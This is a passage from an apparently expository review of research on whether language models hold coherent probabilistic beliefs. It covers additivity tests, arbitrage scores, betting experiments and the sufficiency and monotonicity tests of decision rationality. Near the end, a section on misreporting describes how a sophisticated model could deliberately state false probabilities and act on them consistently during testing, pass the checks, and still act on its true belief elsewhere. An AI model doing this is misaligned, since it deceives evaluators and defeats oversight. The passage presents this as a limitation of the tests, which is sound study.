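| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 |
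| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 |

To separate noise from persistent incoherence, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The variation between wordings gives the noise. Averaging three residuals does not remove all of it. With GLM's noise of 0.53, the average would typically be off by 0.53/√3, or about 0.31, even if the model were otherwise coherent. The estimate therefore subtracts the expected contribution of noise:

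(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual over three wordings)² − noise²/3.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar noise, but their persistent residuals differ. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so averaging more answers should shrink them, while Gemini's often stay on the same side of zero however the question is worded. The interval for the persistent residual excludes zero for four models, though GPT-6.1 Sol's residual is small. The intervals are wide because they rest on only 83 cases from 57 items. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate is 0.00, for instance, but its interval includes residuals larger than GPT-6.1 Sol's.

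The persistent residuals vary from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount would not remove them. A change of scale might still explain them, because its effect also depends on the probabilities in the item. If we apply the shrinkage formula above to the correct answers about the textile plant, the direct answer becomes 0.346 and the rebuilt one 0.335. The residual is then less than 0.05, so shrinkage this mild would explain little of Haiku's 0.35.

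The models did much better when they could calculate the answer. On the source and fault items that stated every number, no model's mean residual was above 0.055. On the multi-part claims described only in words, Gemini's was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the least reasoning before answering, and when a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, the residual was no smaller.

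One set of items concerned the effect of an intervention, such as the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. Nearly all the residuals were close to zero, but on one item DeepSeek answered 0.6735 instead of the correct 0.605. Its answers to the component questions were right, and 0.6735 was exactly the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. It had answered a different question, so this residual is not evidence that it held two beliefs about the intervention.

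### Whether a residual predicts error

Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. The rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error was between 0.40 and 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1.

Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. The residual can never exceed the sum of the direct and rebuilt answers' errors, so when it is large, at least one of the answers must be far from the truth. Potash points out that this makes the residual useful for flagging unreliable answers when nobody knows the truth, but it does not show which answer to distrust. When the residual was large, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

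A small residual does not guarantee accurate answers, since both answers could be wrong by the same amount. Even where residuals were at most 0.1, the average error was between 0.21 and 0.41, depending on the model. Some of the measured error may come from the prompts. When a prompt says "usually", the correct answer depends on a number that the prompt doesn't give.

### Models that return only probabilities

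A typed-decision model answers a declared question with a probability instead of text, so that other software can act on the number. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested one such model, TypeSafe's Jev, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. The researchers asked Jev whether the label was X, whether it was not X, whether it was one of the other two, and which label applied.

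The sum of Jev's stated probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation between repeated requests would have produced an average difference of only 0.013, and averaging two repeats only reduced the difference to 0.063. The stated probabilities for the three single labels added up to 1.14.

Shrinkage towards one half explains part of this. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.38, but coherent answers must average 1/3. Shrinkage strong enough to raise 1/3 to 0.38 would lower 2/3 to 0.62, and Jev's average for "Y or Z" was indeed 0.62. But its average for "not X" was 0.67. Since "not X" and "Y or Z" are the same event, no function of an event's probability can produce both numbers. The wording affects the answer, so order fails as well. Li and colleagues did not test other wordings of each question, so the discrepancy may reflect sensitivity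 to phrasing in general rather than to negation in particular.

They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and obtained its probabilities in two ways. The first compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word. By this measure, the average residual for "X" and "not X" was 0.293, and the model favoured "no" for both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model instead wrote down a probability, the average residual was 0.122, and the two answers tended to add up to more than 1 rather than less. Part of a residual may therefore come from the method used to obtain the probabilities rather than from the model. The written probabilities were also coarse, with 70% of them either 0.05 or 0.95.

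*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* tests the law of total probability by comparing direct choices among specific labels with choices made through broad categories. It uses 2,500 examples for Jev and for another such model, Laya. The probability that each model gave to a broad category often differed from the sum of the probabilities it gave to the specific labels in that category. The average discrepancy was between 0.22 and 0.35 for Jev and between 0.42 and 0.69 for Laya, on a scale where 0 is agreement and 1 is no overlap.

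Some of this discrepancy came from how the models interpreted the categories. Given the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev put all its probability on the correct specific label, paying a bill. When asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave no probability to "banking", where the dataset files bill payments, so the rebuilt probability of the correct label was 0. For Laya, changing only the order of the options moved its direct probabilities by about 0.5 on the same scale, so much of its discrepancy may have nothing to do with the categories.

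### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues asked about 30 scenarios involving future events, both in separate conversations and one after another in a single dialogue. Ten scenarios paired an event with its opposite, ten paired two descriptions of one event, and ten each contained six events, each implying the next or implied by it. In separate conversations, more than half the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and scenario type. In a single dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the axioms in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that does not reason before answering, also improved.

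They conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but lack a persistent representation shared by separate conversations. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second. If a model has answered 35% and someone then asks about the opposite, the earlier answer is still in the conversation, and the model only has to subtract it from 100%. That shows the model can keep its answers consistent, but not that it had a coherent belief before the first question.

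The high rate of violations across conversations is also hard to interpret. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation, however small, and report no estimate of how much of the deviation is noise. Some of the question pairs are not exact opposites or paraphrases. In one pair, the questions are whether Elon Musk will be removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the job on 1 January. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no, so a coherent forecaster could give probabilities that add up to less than 1. In another pair, Filbry and colleagues treat courts "blocking" and "striking down" a rule as the same event, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

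Asking questions together may not be enough to make the answers coherent. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, its average residual for "X" and "not X" was still 0.064. The improvement within a dialogue may depend on the model reading its own earlier answers.

Those earlier answers can also change the probabilities. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. Its own answers gave it no new information about the question, so if its beliefs were coherent, its later probabilities should have equalled its earlier ones on average. Instead, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers before stabilising. Showing the model five answers that it had given independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a steady average is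 necessary for coherence over time but does not prove it.

A related test compares a model's updated beliefs with its own earlier judgments. In a game of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues asked models how well each animal fitted all the answers so far, then compared this with the models' combined judgments about each answer separately. The two diverged after a few questions when models answered without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it reasoned first. This is compatible with Potash's result on reasoning length, because all seven of Potash's models reasoned before answering. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (2026), by Chacha Chen and colleagues, reports a similar test with four fixed hypotheses, in which models' updated probabilities did not consistently match those implied by their own priors and likelihoods.

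### Arbitrage scores

Counting violations treats probabilities that add up to 1.01 the same as probabilities that add up to 1.23. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues instead score forecasters by arbitrage, the profit someone could guarantee by trading against their inconsistent forecasts.

The quadratic scoring rule gives a simple version. Gemini's probabilities for the blockade and its opposite, 0.35 and 0.88, add up to 1.23, which leaves a residual of 0.23. Subtracting half the residual from each gives 0.235 and 0.765, and the new pair scores 0.026 better whether or not the blockade happens. For an event and its opposite, this guaranteed gain is always half the square of the residual, so correcting a small discrepancy improves the score very little.

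How bad an inconsistency is depends on the scoring rule. Gemini gave probabilities of 3% and 10% to two descriptions of the same event, at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan. Under the quadratic rule, this is as bad as giving 50% and 57%. A logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, makes the guaranteed gain more than four times as large for 3% and 10% as for 50% and 57%.

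Researchers still use scores of this kind. Li and colleagues report that one audit found a sure loss of 0.081 for Jev, compared with 0.141 to 0.205 for several open language models without special training. A 2026 workshop paper by Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar proposes arbitrage audits and ways to repair incoherent forecasts. Filbry and colleagues prefer to count violations because anyone who can guarantee a profit can multiply it by raising the stakes. That reasoning applies to a bookmaker's winnings but not to a score with fixed stakes.

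Arbitrage scores do not show why a model's probabilities are incoherent. The guaranteed gain is never negative, so noise in otherwise coherent answers raises the average score. For example, a forecaster who says 0.5 for rain and then either 0.4 or 0.6 for no rain, equally often, is coherent on average but offers a guaranteed profit every time. If the two numbers come from separate conversations, there may also be no single decision-maker that would accept both trades.

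### Designs that separate the causes

Repeating each question in many fresh conversations reduces the effect of noise and can also show whether the model's beliefs merely vary between conversations. Suppose the model would give probabilities of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain in one conversation, and 0.5 for each in another. Asking about rain in the first and no rain in the second gives a total of 0.8. But the averages over both conversations, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1, because an average of coherent probabilities is coherent. If the averages over many conversations still break additivity, random differences between coherent beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. The question may be changing the belief, for example if asking about "no blockade" brings different considerations into the answer.

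Averaging across conversations does not work for the law of total probability, because that law multiplies probabilities. Suppose rain is possible only if the barometer falls. In half of the conversations, the model gives 0.8 to a falling barometer and 0.8 to rain if it falls, so it gives 0.64 to rain. In the other half, it gives 0.2 to each, so it gives 0.04 to rain. The average probability of rain is 0.34, but the other two probabilities both average 0.5, and their product is 0.25. This residual would persist however often the researcher repeated the questions, even though every conversation is coherent. Potash's prompts contain all the relevant evidence, which should keep the answers from differing this much between conversations, but a persistent residual in the test of this law does not prove that any single conversation was incoherent.

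To identify a change of scale, a researcher needs several identities about the same events, including one for a division into three or more events. Questions with known chances, like the dice questions Offerman and colleagues used to correct people's reports, could in principle reveal the scale directly. This may fail for language models, because a model can calculate the chances of dice exactly and still use a distorted scale for a political forecast.

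Asking about nested events, or about one event described in different ways, can show that a model ranks events in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas in October 2026, but 80% to its controlling at least 75%, even though the second event implies the first. If repeated answers kept this order, no change of scale could make the probabilities coherent. Defining the terms in every prompt, as Li and colleagues did with their labels, makes it less likely that the model is answering about two different events. None of these studies combines all the controls. Potash varied the wording but tested mainly one identity, Li and colleagues tested several identities with one wording each, and Filbry and colleagues compared separate conversations with a single dialogue but did not separate out the noise.

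Even coherent answers would not show that the model has the corresponding beliefs. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for counting something inside a language model as a belief. It should be accurate about what the model is in a position to know, coherent with the model's other beliefs, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its behaviour. A model could give coherent probabilities for a claim and its negation by subtracting its first answer from 1, without the resulting number affecting anything else it did. To test whether the model uses a belief, a researcher has to give it a decision that the belief ought to affect.

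## Testing a language model's stated probabilities against its choices

A bet is the simplest decision of this kind. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and a market sells bets on it at 0.45, a model whose goal is to make money should bet at least a small amount on the event, even if it is risk-averse. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, do this on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

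### Betting against one's own forecast

Each model gave a probability for the event, either as a written number or through the relative probabilities of "T" and "F" as its next word. It was then given the market's probability and an imaginary 100 dollars to bet with. Its instructions were to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money. To maximise the expected logarithm, an agent whose probability *p* is above the market's probability *m* should bet the fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of its money on the event. If *p* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.45, that is about 27 dollars. To maximise expected money, the same agent should bet all 100.

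No model bet on the side its stated probability favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often did so in less than half. With the logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. Most of the models could do the arithmetic, though. When the event was a fair coin toss priced at 0.25 or 0.75, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. The models were also fairly consistent across the two utilities, with a correlation of about 85 to 90% between the directions of their bets, so their bets followed something stable other than the probabilities they stated.

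The betting prompt may be partly responsible. It tells the model to form its own estimate before comparing it with the market's, so the model may bet on a new estimate instead of the one it gave earlier. Moving part of the way towards the market would not reverse the bet. If the market's estimate is 0.45, a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 is still above it. But if the model had first said 0.47, a small random change could reverse the bet. Random changes that were as likely to go up as down would still leave at least half the bets consistent with the earlier estimates, so they cannot explain the GPT models' results, but a habit of betting on the same side could. The sample prompt includes a worked example in which the model's estimate is ten points above the market's and the right bet is "yes". A model that copied the example every time would contradict itself whenever its stated probability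 was below the market's.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a more favourable result, finding that models made approximately rational decisions given their stated chances of success. The models estimated their chances of succeeding at tasks and decided whether to accept contracts whose profit depended on success. The researchers did not tell the models how to value money, but inferred a utility function for each model from its decisions.

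How researchers measure confidence can also change the result. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers, for example by telling a model its answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept the answer. The more confident a consistent model is in an answer, the more often it should keep it. On a consistency scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when its confidence was measured from next-word probabilities, but 0.64 when it was measured by how often 100 repeated answers agreed with the original.

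### A near-rational agent with unknown utilities

A bet tests an agent's beliefs only if we know the agent's utilities. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a test that doesn't require knowing them. A model states the probability that a patient has a disease, and in a separate conversation it diagnoses the disease, clears the patient or defers the decision. They then check whether any rational agent, whatever its utilities, could make these choices if the stated probabilities were its beliefs.

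Language models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so requiring them to maximise utility exactly would be too strict. Yamin and colleagues use a weaker standard, the perturbed utility maximiser. This agent has some chance of taking each action, and it sets those chances to maximise

average expected utility − *C*(chances),

where *C* is a cost that depends only on the chances. The cost can, for example, make it expensive to choose one action with near certainty. One common cost function leads to the logit rule, under which the chance of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility. Suppose a correct diagnosis has a utility of 1, a wrong one has a utility of 0, and the agent cannot defer. If its belief in illness is 0.6, its two actions have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so it diagnoses illness with a chance of about 0.55. If we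 multiply its utilities by ten, the chance rises to 0.88, because the cost now matters less.

The utilities may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the evidence about the patient. Without this restriction, we could explain away any mismatch between the model's stated probabilities and its choices. Suppose a model assigns one patient a 0.1 probability of illness and diagnoses illness, then assigns another a 0.5 probability and clears him. We could fit both choices by assuming that missing the disease is twenty times as bad as a false alarm for the first patient, but only half as bad for the second. Wilder notes more generally in *do llms have beliefs* that we can rationalise any behaviour if we may attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the agent.

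### Sufficiency and monotonicity

The beliefs and choices of a perturbed utility maximiser must meet two conditions. One of them, sufficiency, requires that once we know the agent's belief, its action gives no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 200 patients. It diagnoses illness in 100 of them, of whom 50 are ill, and clears the other 100, of whom 10 are ill. Since 60 of the 200 are ill, its stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But its diagnoses separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones, using information that its stated probability left out. An agent that really had a belief of 0.3 about every patient might still diagnose some and clear others, because its choices are partly random, but about 30 patients in each group would then be ill.

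A model can meet this condition with inaccurate probabilities. If 60% of the patients in both groups were ill, 0.3 would be a bad forecast, but the action would give no further information about who was ill. The scale of the numbers does not matter either, because squaring every stated probability leaves the same patients grouped together. Yamin and colleagues also prove that agents that distort probabilities when they choose, as in prospect theory, satisfy sufficiency, so an unusual attitude to risk cannot explain a failure.

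The other condition, cyclic monotonicity, concerns how choices change with belief. Take any list of beliefs arranged in a circle, and let the agent use the choice chances from each belief at the next one. Its total expected utility must not rise. With two states, the condition becomes simpler. For each action *a*, let *d*ₐ be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. If *q*ₐ(*p*) is the chance of taking action *a* when the belief is *p*, then

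*m*(*p*) = the sum over actions of *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ

must never fall as *p* rises. In other words, the agent must move towards actions that do relatively better when the patient is ill.

To see why, suppose the agent uses one set of chances at *p* and another at a higher belief *p*′. Each set is optimal for its own belief, so swapping them cannot make the agent better off in total. The swap leaves the total cost unchanged, so it can only affect expected utility. This gives

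(*p*′ − *p*)(*m*(*p*′) − *m*(*p*)) ≥ 0,

so *m*(*p*′) cannot be less than *m*(*p*).

Researchers don't know the *d* values, so they look for any that work, as long as the values are not all equal. Here is an invented example:

| Stated probability | Diagnoses illness | Defers | Clears patient | *m* if the *d* values are 1, 0.5, 0 | *m* if they are 0.5, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.175 | 0.275 |
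| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.500 | 0.700 |

With the more natural values, *m* decreases between 0.6 and 0.8. But it rises throughout if deferring is the action that gains most when the patient is ill, so the model passes. A model that diagnoses illness less often as its stated probability rises can also pass, because its choices could be those of an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses. Pal and colleagues' test would detect the equivalent mistake in betting, because it assumes that a model's utility increases with money.

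Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's answers meet both conditions if and only if some perturbed utility maximiser holds the stated probabilities as its beliefs and produces exactly the same pattern of beliefs, actions and outcomes. The proof uses a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar to construct a cost *C* that makes the observed choice chances optimal. The constructed agent chooses its action using only the stated probability. Sufficiency ensures that its actions relate to the outcomes as the model's do.

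### Four models and four diagnoses

The experiment tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. Two of the four tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on fever and colic in children, used probability models that an expert in pediatric medicine had built. For each task, Yamin and colleagues sampled 200 cases and repeated each five times.

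The decision prompt asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. It did not mention treatment or the consequences of a mistake, and it defined "yes" to mean that the patient likely had the condition. The model's "action" was therefore close to a second statement of its belief, which should have made agreement with its stated probability easier.

All 16 combinations of model and task nevertheless failed sufficiency. Yamin and colleagues estimated how much information the action gave about the outcome once they knew the stated probability, and every confidence interval was above zero. To measure the size of the failures, they trained a statistical model to predict illness from the stated probability, then added the action. The table shows how much this reduced the mean squared error, with an asterisk where the 95% interval was entirely above zero:

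| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4%* | 9.9%* | 22.4%* | 14.6%* |
| Colic | 6.3% | 6.9%* | −3.5% | 11.1%* |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9%* | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30%* |

The action clearly improved the prediction in only eight of the 16 combinations. On average it reduced the error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek, and by about 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' stated probabilities are imperfect but informative summaries of what guides their decisions. Wilder, a co-author, thinks the models come close enough to make it useful to describe them as having beliefs in tasks like these. The heart disease results support these conclusions least, since even DeepSeek's actions there contained a good deal of information that its stated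 probabilities lacked.

Yamin and colleagues tested monotonicity by dividing the stated probabilities into five groups and looking for *d* values between 0 and 1 that made the smallest rise in *m* between neighbouring groups as large as possible. This smallest rise was clearly positive in nine combinations. In six others, the interval included zero but no negative values. Only Llama on fever clearly violated monotonicity, with a smallest rise of −0.011. Llama on colic had the highest monotonicity score, 0.266, but also the strongest evidence against sufficiency. Its choices moved steadily with its stated probability, but they also reflected information that the probability left out.

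A rational agent's belief about a patient should not depend on how someone will score its answer. Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the stated probabilities changed by about as much as they did between repeats of the ordinary prompt. Llama's changed by 0.22 on average, more than twice as much as between repeats. On diabetes they changed by 0.25, compared with 0.04 between repeats. If Llama had a stable belief, at least one of the two prompts must have failed to elicit it. The other models' steadiness is weak evidence of honesty, because they may have ignored the scoring rule. Naming absolute error as the score, as one prompt in the paper's appendix does, would be a better check. That score favours reports of 0 or 1, so a model that kept giving intermediate probabilities would not be responding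 to the rule.

### Noise in a single report

Random variation in the stated probabilities could produce failures of sufficiency even in a model that had stable beliefs and acted on them. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.10.

Suppose a model's belief that a patient is ill is 0.4 for half of its patients and 0.6 for the other half. Both beliefs are accurate, and the model diagnoses illness only in the second group. When asked for a probability, it reports its belief plus or minus 0.1, at random, so a report of 0.5 can come from either group. Among the patients with that report, 60% of those it diagnoses are ill, compared with 40% of those it clears. Sufficiency therefore fails, even though the model's beliefs are accurate and its choices follow them exactly.

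In this example, adding the action reduces the squared error by only 2%. Noise matters more if the model's beliefs are too close to one half, as earlier studies of stated probabilities suggest they can be. If the actual rates of illness are 20% and 80% but the model's beliefs are still 0.4 and 0.6, then with the same noise, adding the action reduces the error by 22%, about as much as for DeepSeek on heart disease. Noise alone could therefore explain the small effects, and perhaps some of the large ones.

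Averaging the five answers about each patient would reduce the noise from 0.10 to about 0.045. If sufficiency still failed by as much, noise would be a much less likely explanation. Yamin and colleagues do not report this test. All 16 failures remained when they recalibrated the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies, but recalibration cannot separate two patients who were given the same probability. Smolin and Wilder treat a stated probability as a directional measure of an underlying belief, which allows the two to differ.

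The repeats also make the rejections in all 16 combinations less convincing than they look. The estimate of how much the action reveals compares each answer with its three nearest neighbours. Several of these neighbours may be answers about the same patient, who has only one outcome, so the action can seem informative by chance if the analysis treats repeats as independent. The prediction errors in the table are a safer guide because Yamin and colleagues kept all five answers about a patient together when they split the data for training and testing.

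An honest agent could also fail because its utilities depend on the evidence. Suppose it gives every patient a 0.3 probability of being ill, but 20% of the young patients and 40% of the old ones are ill. It thinks missing the disease is worse in a young patient, so it diagnoses the young and clears the old. Its actions then help predict who is ill, although it stated its belief correctly every time. Doctors may have good reasons to weigh mistakes differently for different patients, but the definition excludes such utilities.

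### Beliefs that need not be a probability distribution

Yamin and colleagues also tested the law of total probability. They compared each model's direct probability of illness with one rebuilt from its answers for each possible value of an undisclosed patient attribute. The two usually differed by much more than they did for a statistical model trained on the actual frequencies. No language model consistently did best, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. Some of the difference must be noise. If the attribute had two equally likely values and each probability of illness had a standard deviation of 0.10, the direct and rebuilt answers would typically be about 0.12 apart even with coherent underlying beliefs.

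Pal and colleagues found a related failure when they showed models part of a patient's record and then the rest. Each model's new probability of diabetes should have followed from its earlier probability and its answers about how likely the new evidence was. The probability it gave typically differed from the one those answers implied by about 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and by about 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability it gave after seeing the whole record predicted the diagnosis less well than the one it gave after seeing only part.

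Yamin and colleagues remark that an agent could satisfy their definition of good decisions even if its beliefs were not a valid probability distribution. This is true, but some departures from the probability axioms affect choice differently from others.

As with the weights in Wald's theorem, it does not matter what an agent's beliefs add up to, as long as the total is the same in every case. If its beliefs in illness and health add up to 2 for every patient, halving them and doubling its unknown utilities leaves its choices the same.

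If the total of the agent's beliefs varies with the evidence, so does how strongly the agent favours the better option. Suppose the agent follows the logit rule, with utilities of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. If its beliefs are 0.6 for illness and 0.4 against, it diagnoses illness with a probability of 0.55. If its beliefs for another patient are 1.2 and 0.8, their ratio is the same, but the gap between the expected utilities doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the probability rises to 0.60. An exact maximiser would treat the two patients alike. The perturbed agent doesn't, because it also weighs the cost *C*, which does not grow with its beliefs.

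Choices between these two actions cannot show whether the beliefs about the second patient add up to 2. A coherent agent with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 has the same gap of 0.4 and also diagnoses illness with probability 0.60. A third action, deferring, can distinguish the two agents. Suppose deferring has a utility of 0.6 whether or not the patient is ill. For the agent with beliefs of 1.2 and 0.8, deferring scores 1.2, the same as diagnosing illness, so it is equally likely to do either. For the coherent agent, deferring scores 0.6 and diagnosing illness scores 0.7, so it is more likely to diagnose illness than to defer.

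The experiment did not test whether the stated probabilities add up in this way. The prompt asked for probabilities for both "No" and "Yes", but the analysis uses only the probability for "Yes" and takes the probability of health to be one minus that number. A model could therefore pass both decision tests even if its stated probabilities did not add up.

The definition also doesn't constrain how beliefs under different evidence relate. An agent might give a probability of 0.3 for a patient of unknown age, but 0.5 if it learns she is young and 0.6 if it learns she is old. If it chooses sensibly by each number, it satisfies the definition, but it still violates the law of total probability and, like the forecaster with the barometer, is open to a Dutch book.

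### Misreporting that passes the tests

When there are two states, sufficiency depends only on which patients receive the same stated probability, and monotonicity depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so applying any increasing function to them leaves the results the same. Suppose a model usually diagnoses illness when its belief is above one half, because it thinks a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad. If it reports the square of each belief, it seems to diagnose illness when its belief is above one quarter, and an observer would conclude that it thinks a missed disease is three times as bad as a false alarm. The tests cannot show whether the model misreports its beliefs or has those utilities.

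A model can even pass without using its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports random probabilities and acts at random. Its actions carry no information about the outcome, so it satisfies sufficiency. Its chance of choosing each action is the same at every stated probability, so it also satisfies the weak form of monotonicity, which only requires that *m* never fall. The strict form, which requires *m* to rise, would exclude it.

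Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass the test while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.6 that each of certain patients is ill but pretends to think illness is unlikely. It says 0.1 for each of them and, in the separate conversation, clears them, as an agent with a belief of 0.1 might. To pass, it has to keep pretending in both conversations and give up the decisions it would otherwise have made. It could still act on 0.6 when it assesses such a patient outside the test.

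## Inferring a language model's belief from many of its answers

A model that estimates a patient's probability of kidney disease at 0.3 may estimate 0.4 when asked again, and its decisions may not exactly fit either number. Smolin and Wilder therefore ask 16 questions about each case instead of treating the answer to any one prompt as the model's belief. They then test whether they can predict the answers from a single hidden number.

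### One number behind sixteen answers

The cases come from three domains. In the first, the model reads a real patient's profile from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify which of them are secretly werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about two conditions of a social science experiment and judges whether the first produced the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each domain and tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

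Three of the questions are about likelihood. The model gives a probability, picks a range that contains it, and picks a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 are about decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, about each case. The stated probability varies randomly but equals *z* on average, which fixes the scale. For each decision,

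log-odds of saying yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

where *b* is positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the decision but not on the case. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend screening or not when *z* is 0.2. If *b* is 4, it recommends screening 4% of the time at 0.1 and 90% of the time at 0.3. If *b* is 1, those figures are 31% and 63%, so knowing the belief helps much less in predicting the decision.

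Without these restrictions, the inference would be uninformative, because a single number with enough digits could encode any 16 answers. The restrictions follow the sufficiency and monotonicity conditions that Yamin, Tang and colleagues derived for approximately rational agents.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves separately for each model and domain, and held out a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. For less capable models, they scored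 much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

The predictions also worked for a kind of decision and for a domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the curves. Accuracy stayed high for the strongest models but fell considerably for the weaker ones.

For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted decisions over 90% as well as the full set of other answers did, measured as concordance above chance, so little is lost by asking only for that probability. Weak models' stated probabilities summarized their beliefs much less well, and those beliefs were less closely related to their decisions.

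None of this shows whether a model's probabilities add up, because all the questions are about the same event, never its opposite, and concordance depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that assigned 0.6 to kidney disease and would have assigned 0.8 to its absence could score as well as a coherent one.

### Three descriptions of one decision

Twelve of the decisions come in matched groups of three. One group has a threshold of 20%. In its first version, the model has to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In the second, it decides whether to screen, knowing that missing the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, it decides whether to take a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points on average,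 which is positive when *p* is above 20%. A model that maximises expected points should therefore change its decision at the same probability in all three versions. The other groups have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

The fitted curves give the belief at which each model was equally likely to act or not. Of the three models Smolin and Wilder compare in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models' thresholds also varied between versions of the same decision, and these models often accepted a bet only at a higher belief.

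Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, because their answers vary systematically with *z*, but that these models may not hold the beliefs directly as probabilities. Such a model may decide about screening without first working out the probability it would have stated and comparing it with 20%.

A different scale of belief could explain part of this. Suppose a model told to act at 0.2 instead acts when *z* reaches 0.3, in every version of the decision. Its 0.3 may correspond to what people usually call 0.2, and a change of scale would then make its answers consistent. But if it acts at 0.3 in one version and at 0.5 when the same decision is presented as a bet, no single change of scale can fit both. The model might be averse to risk, a possibility Smolin and Wilder leave open, or it might have misread the payoffs.

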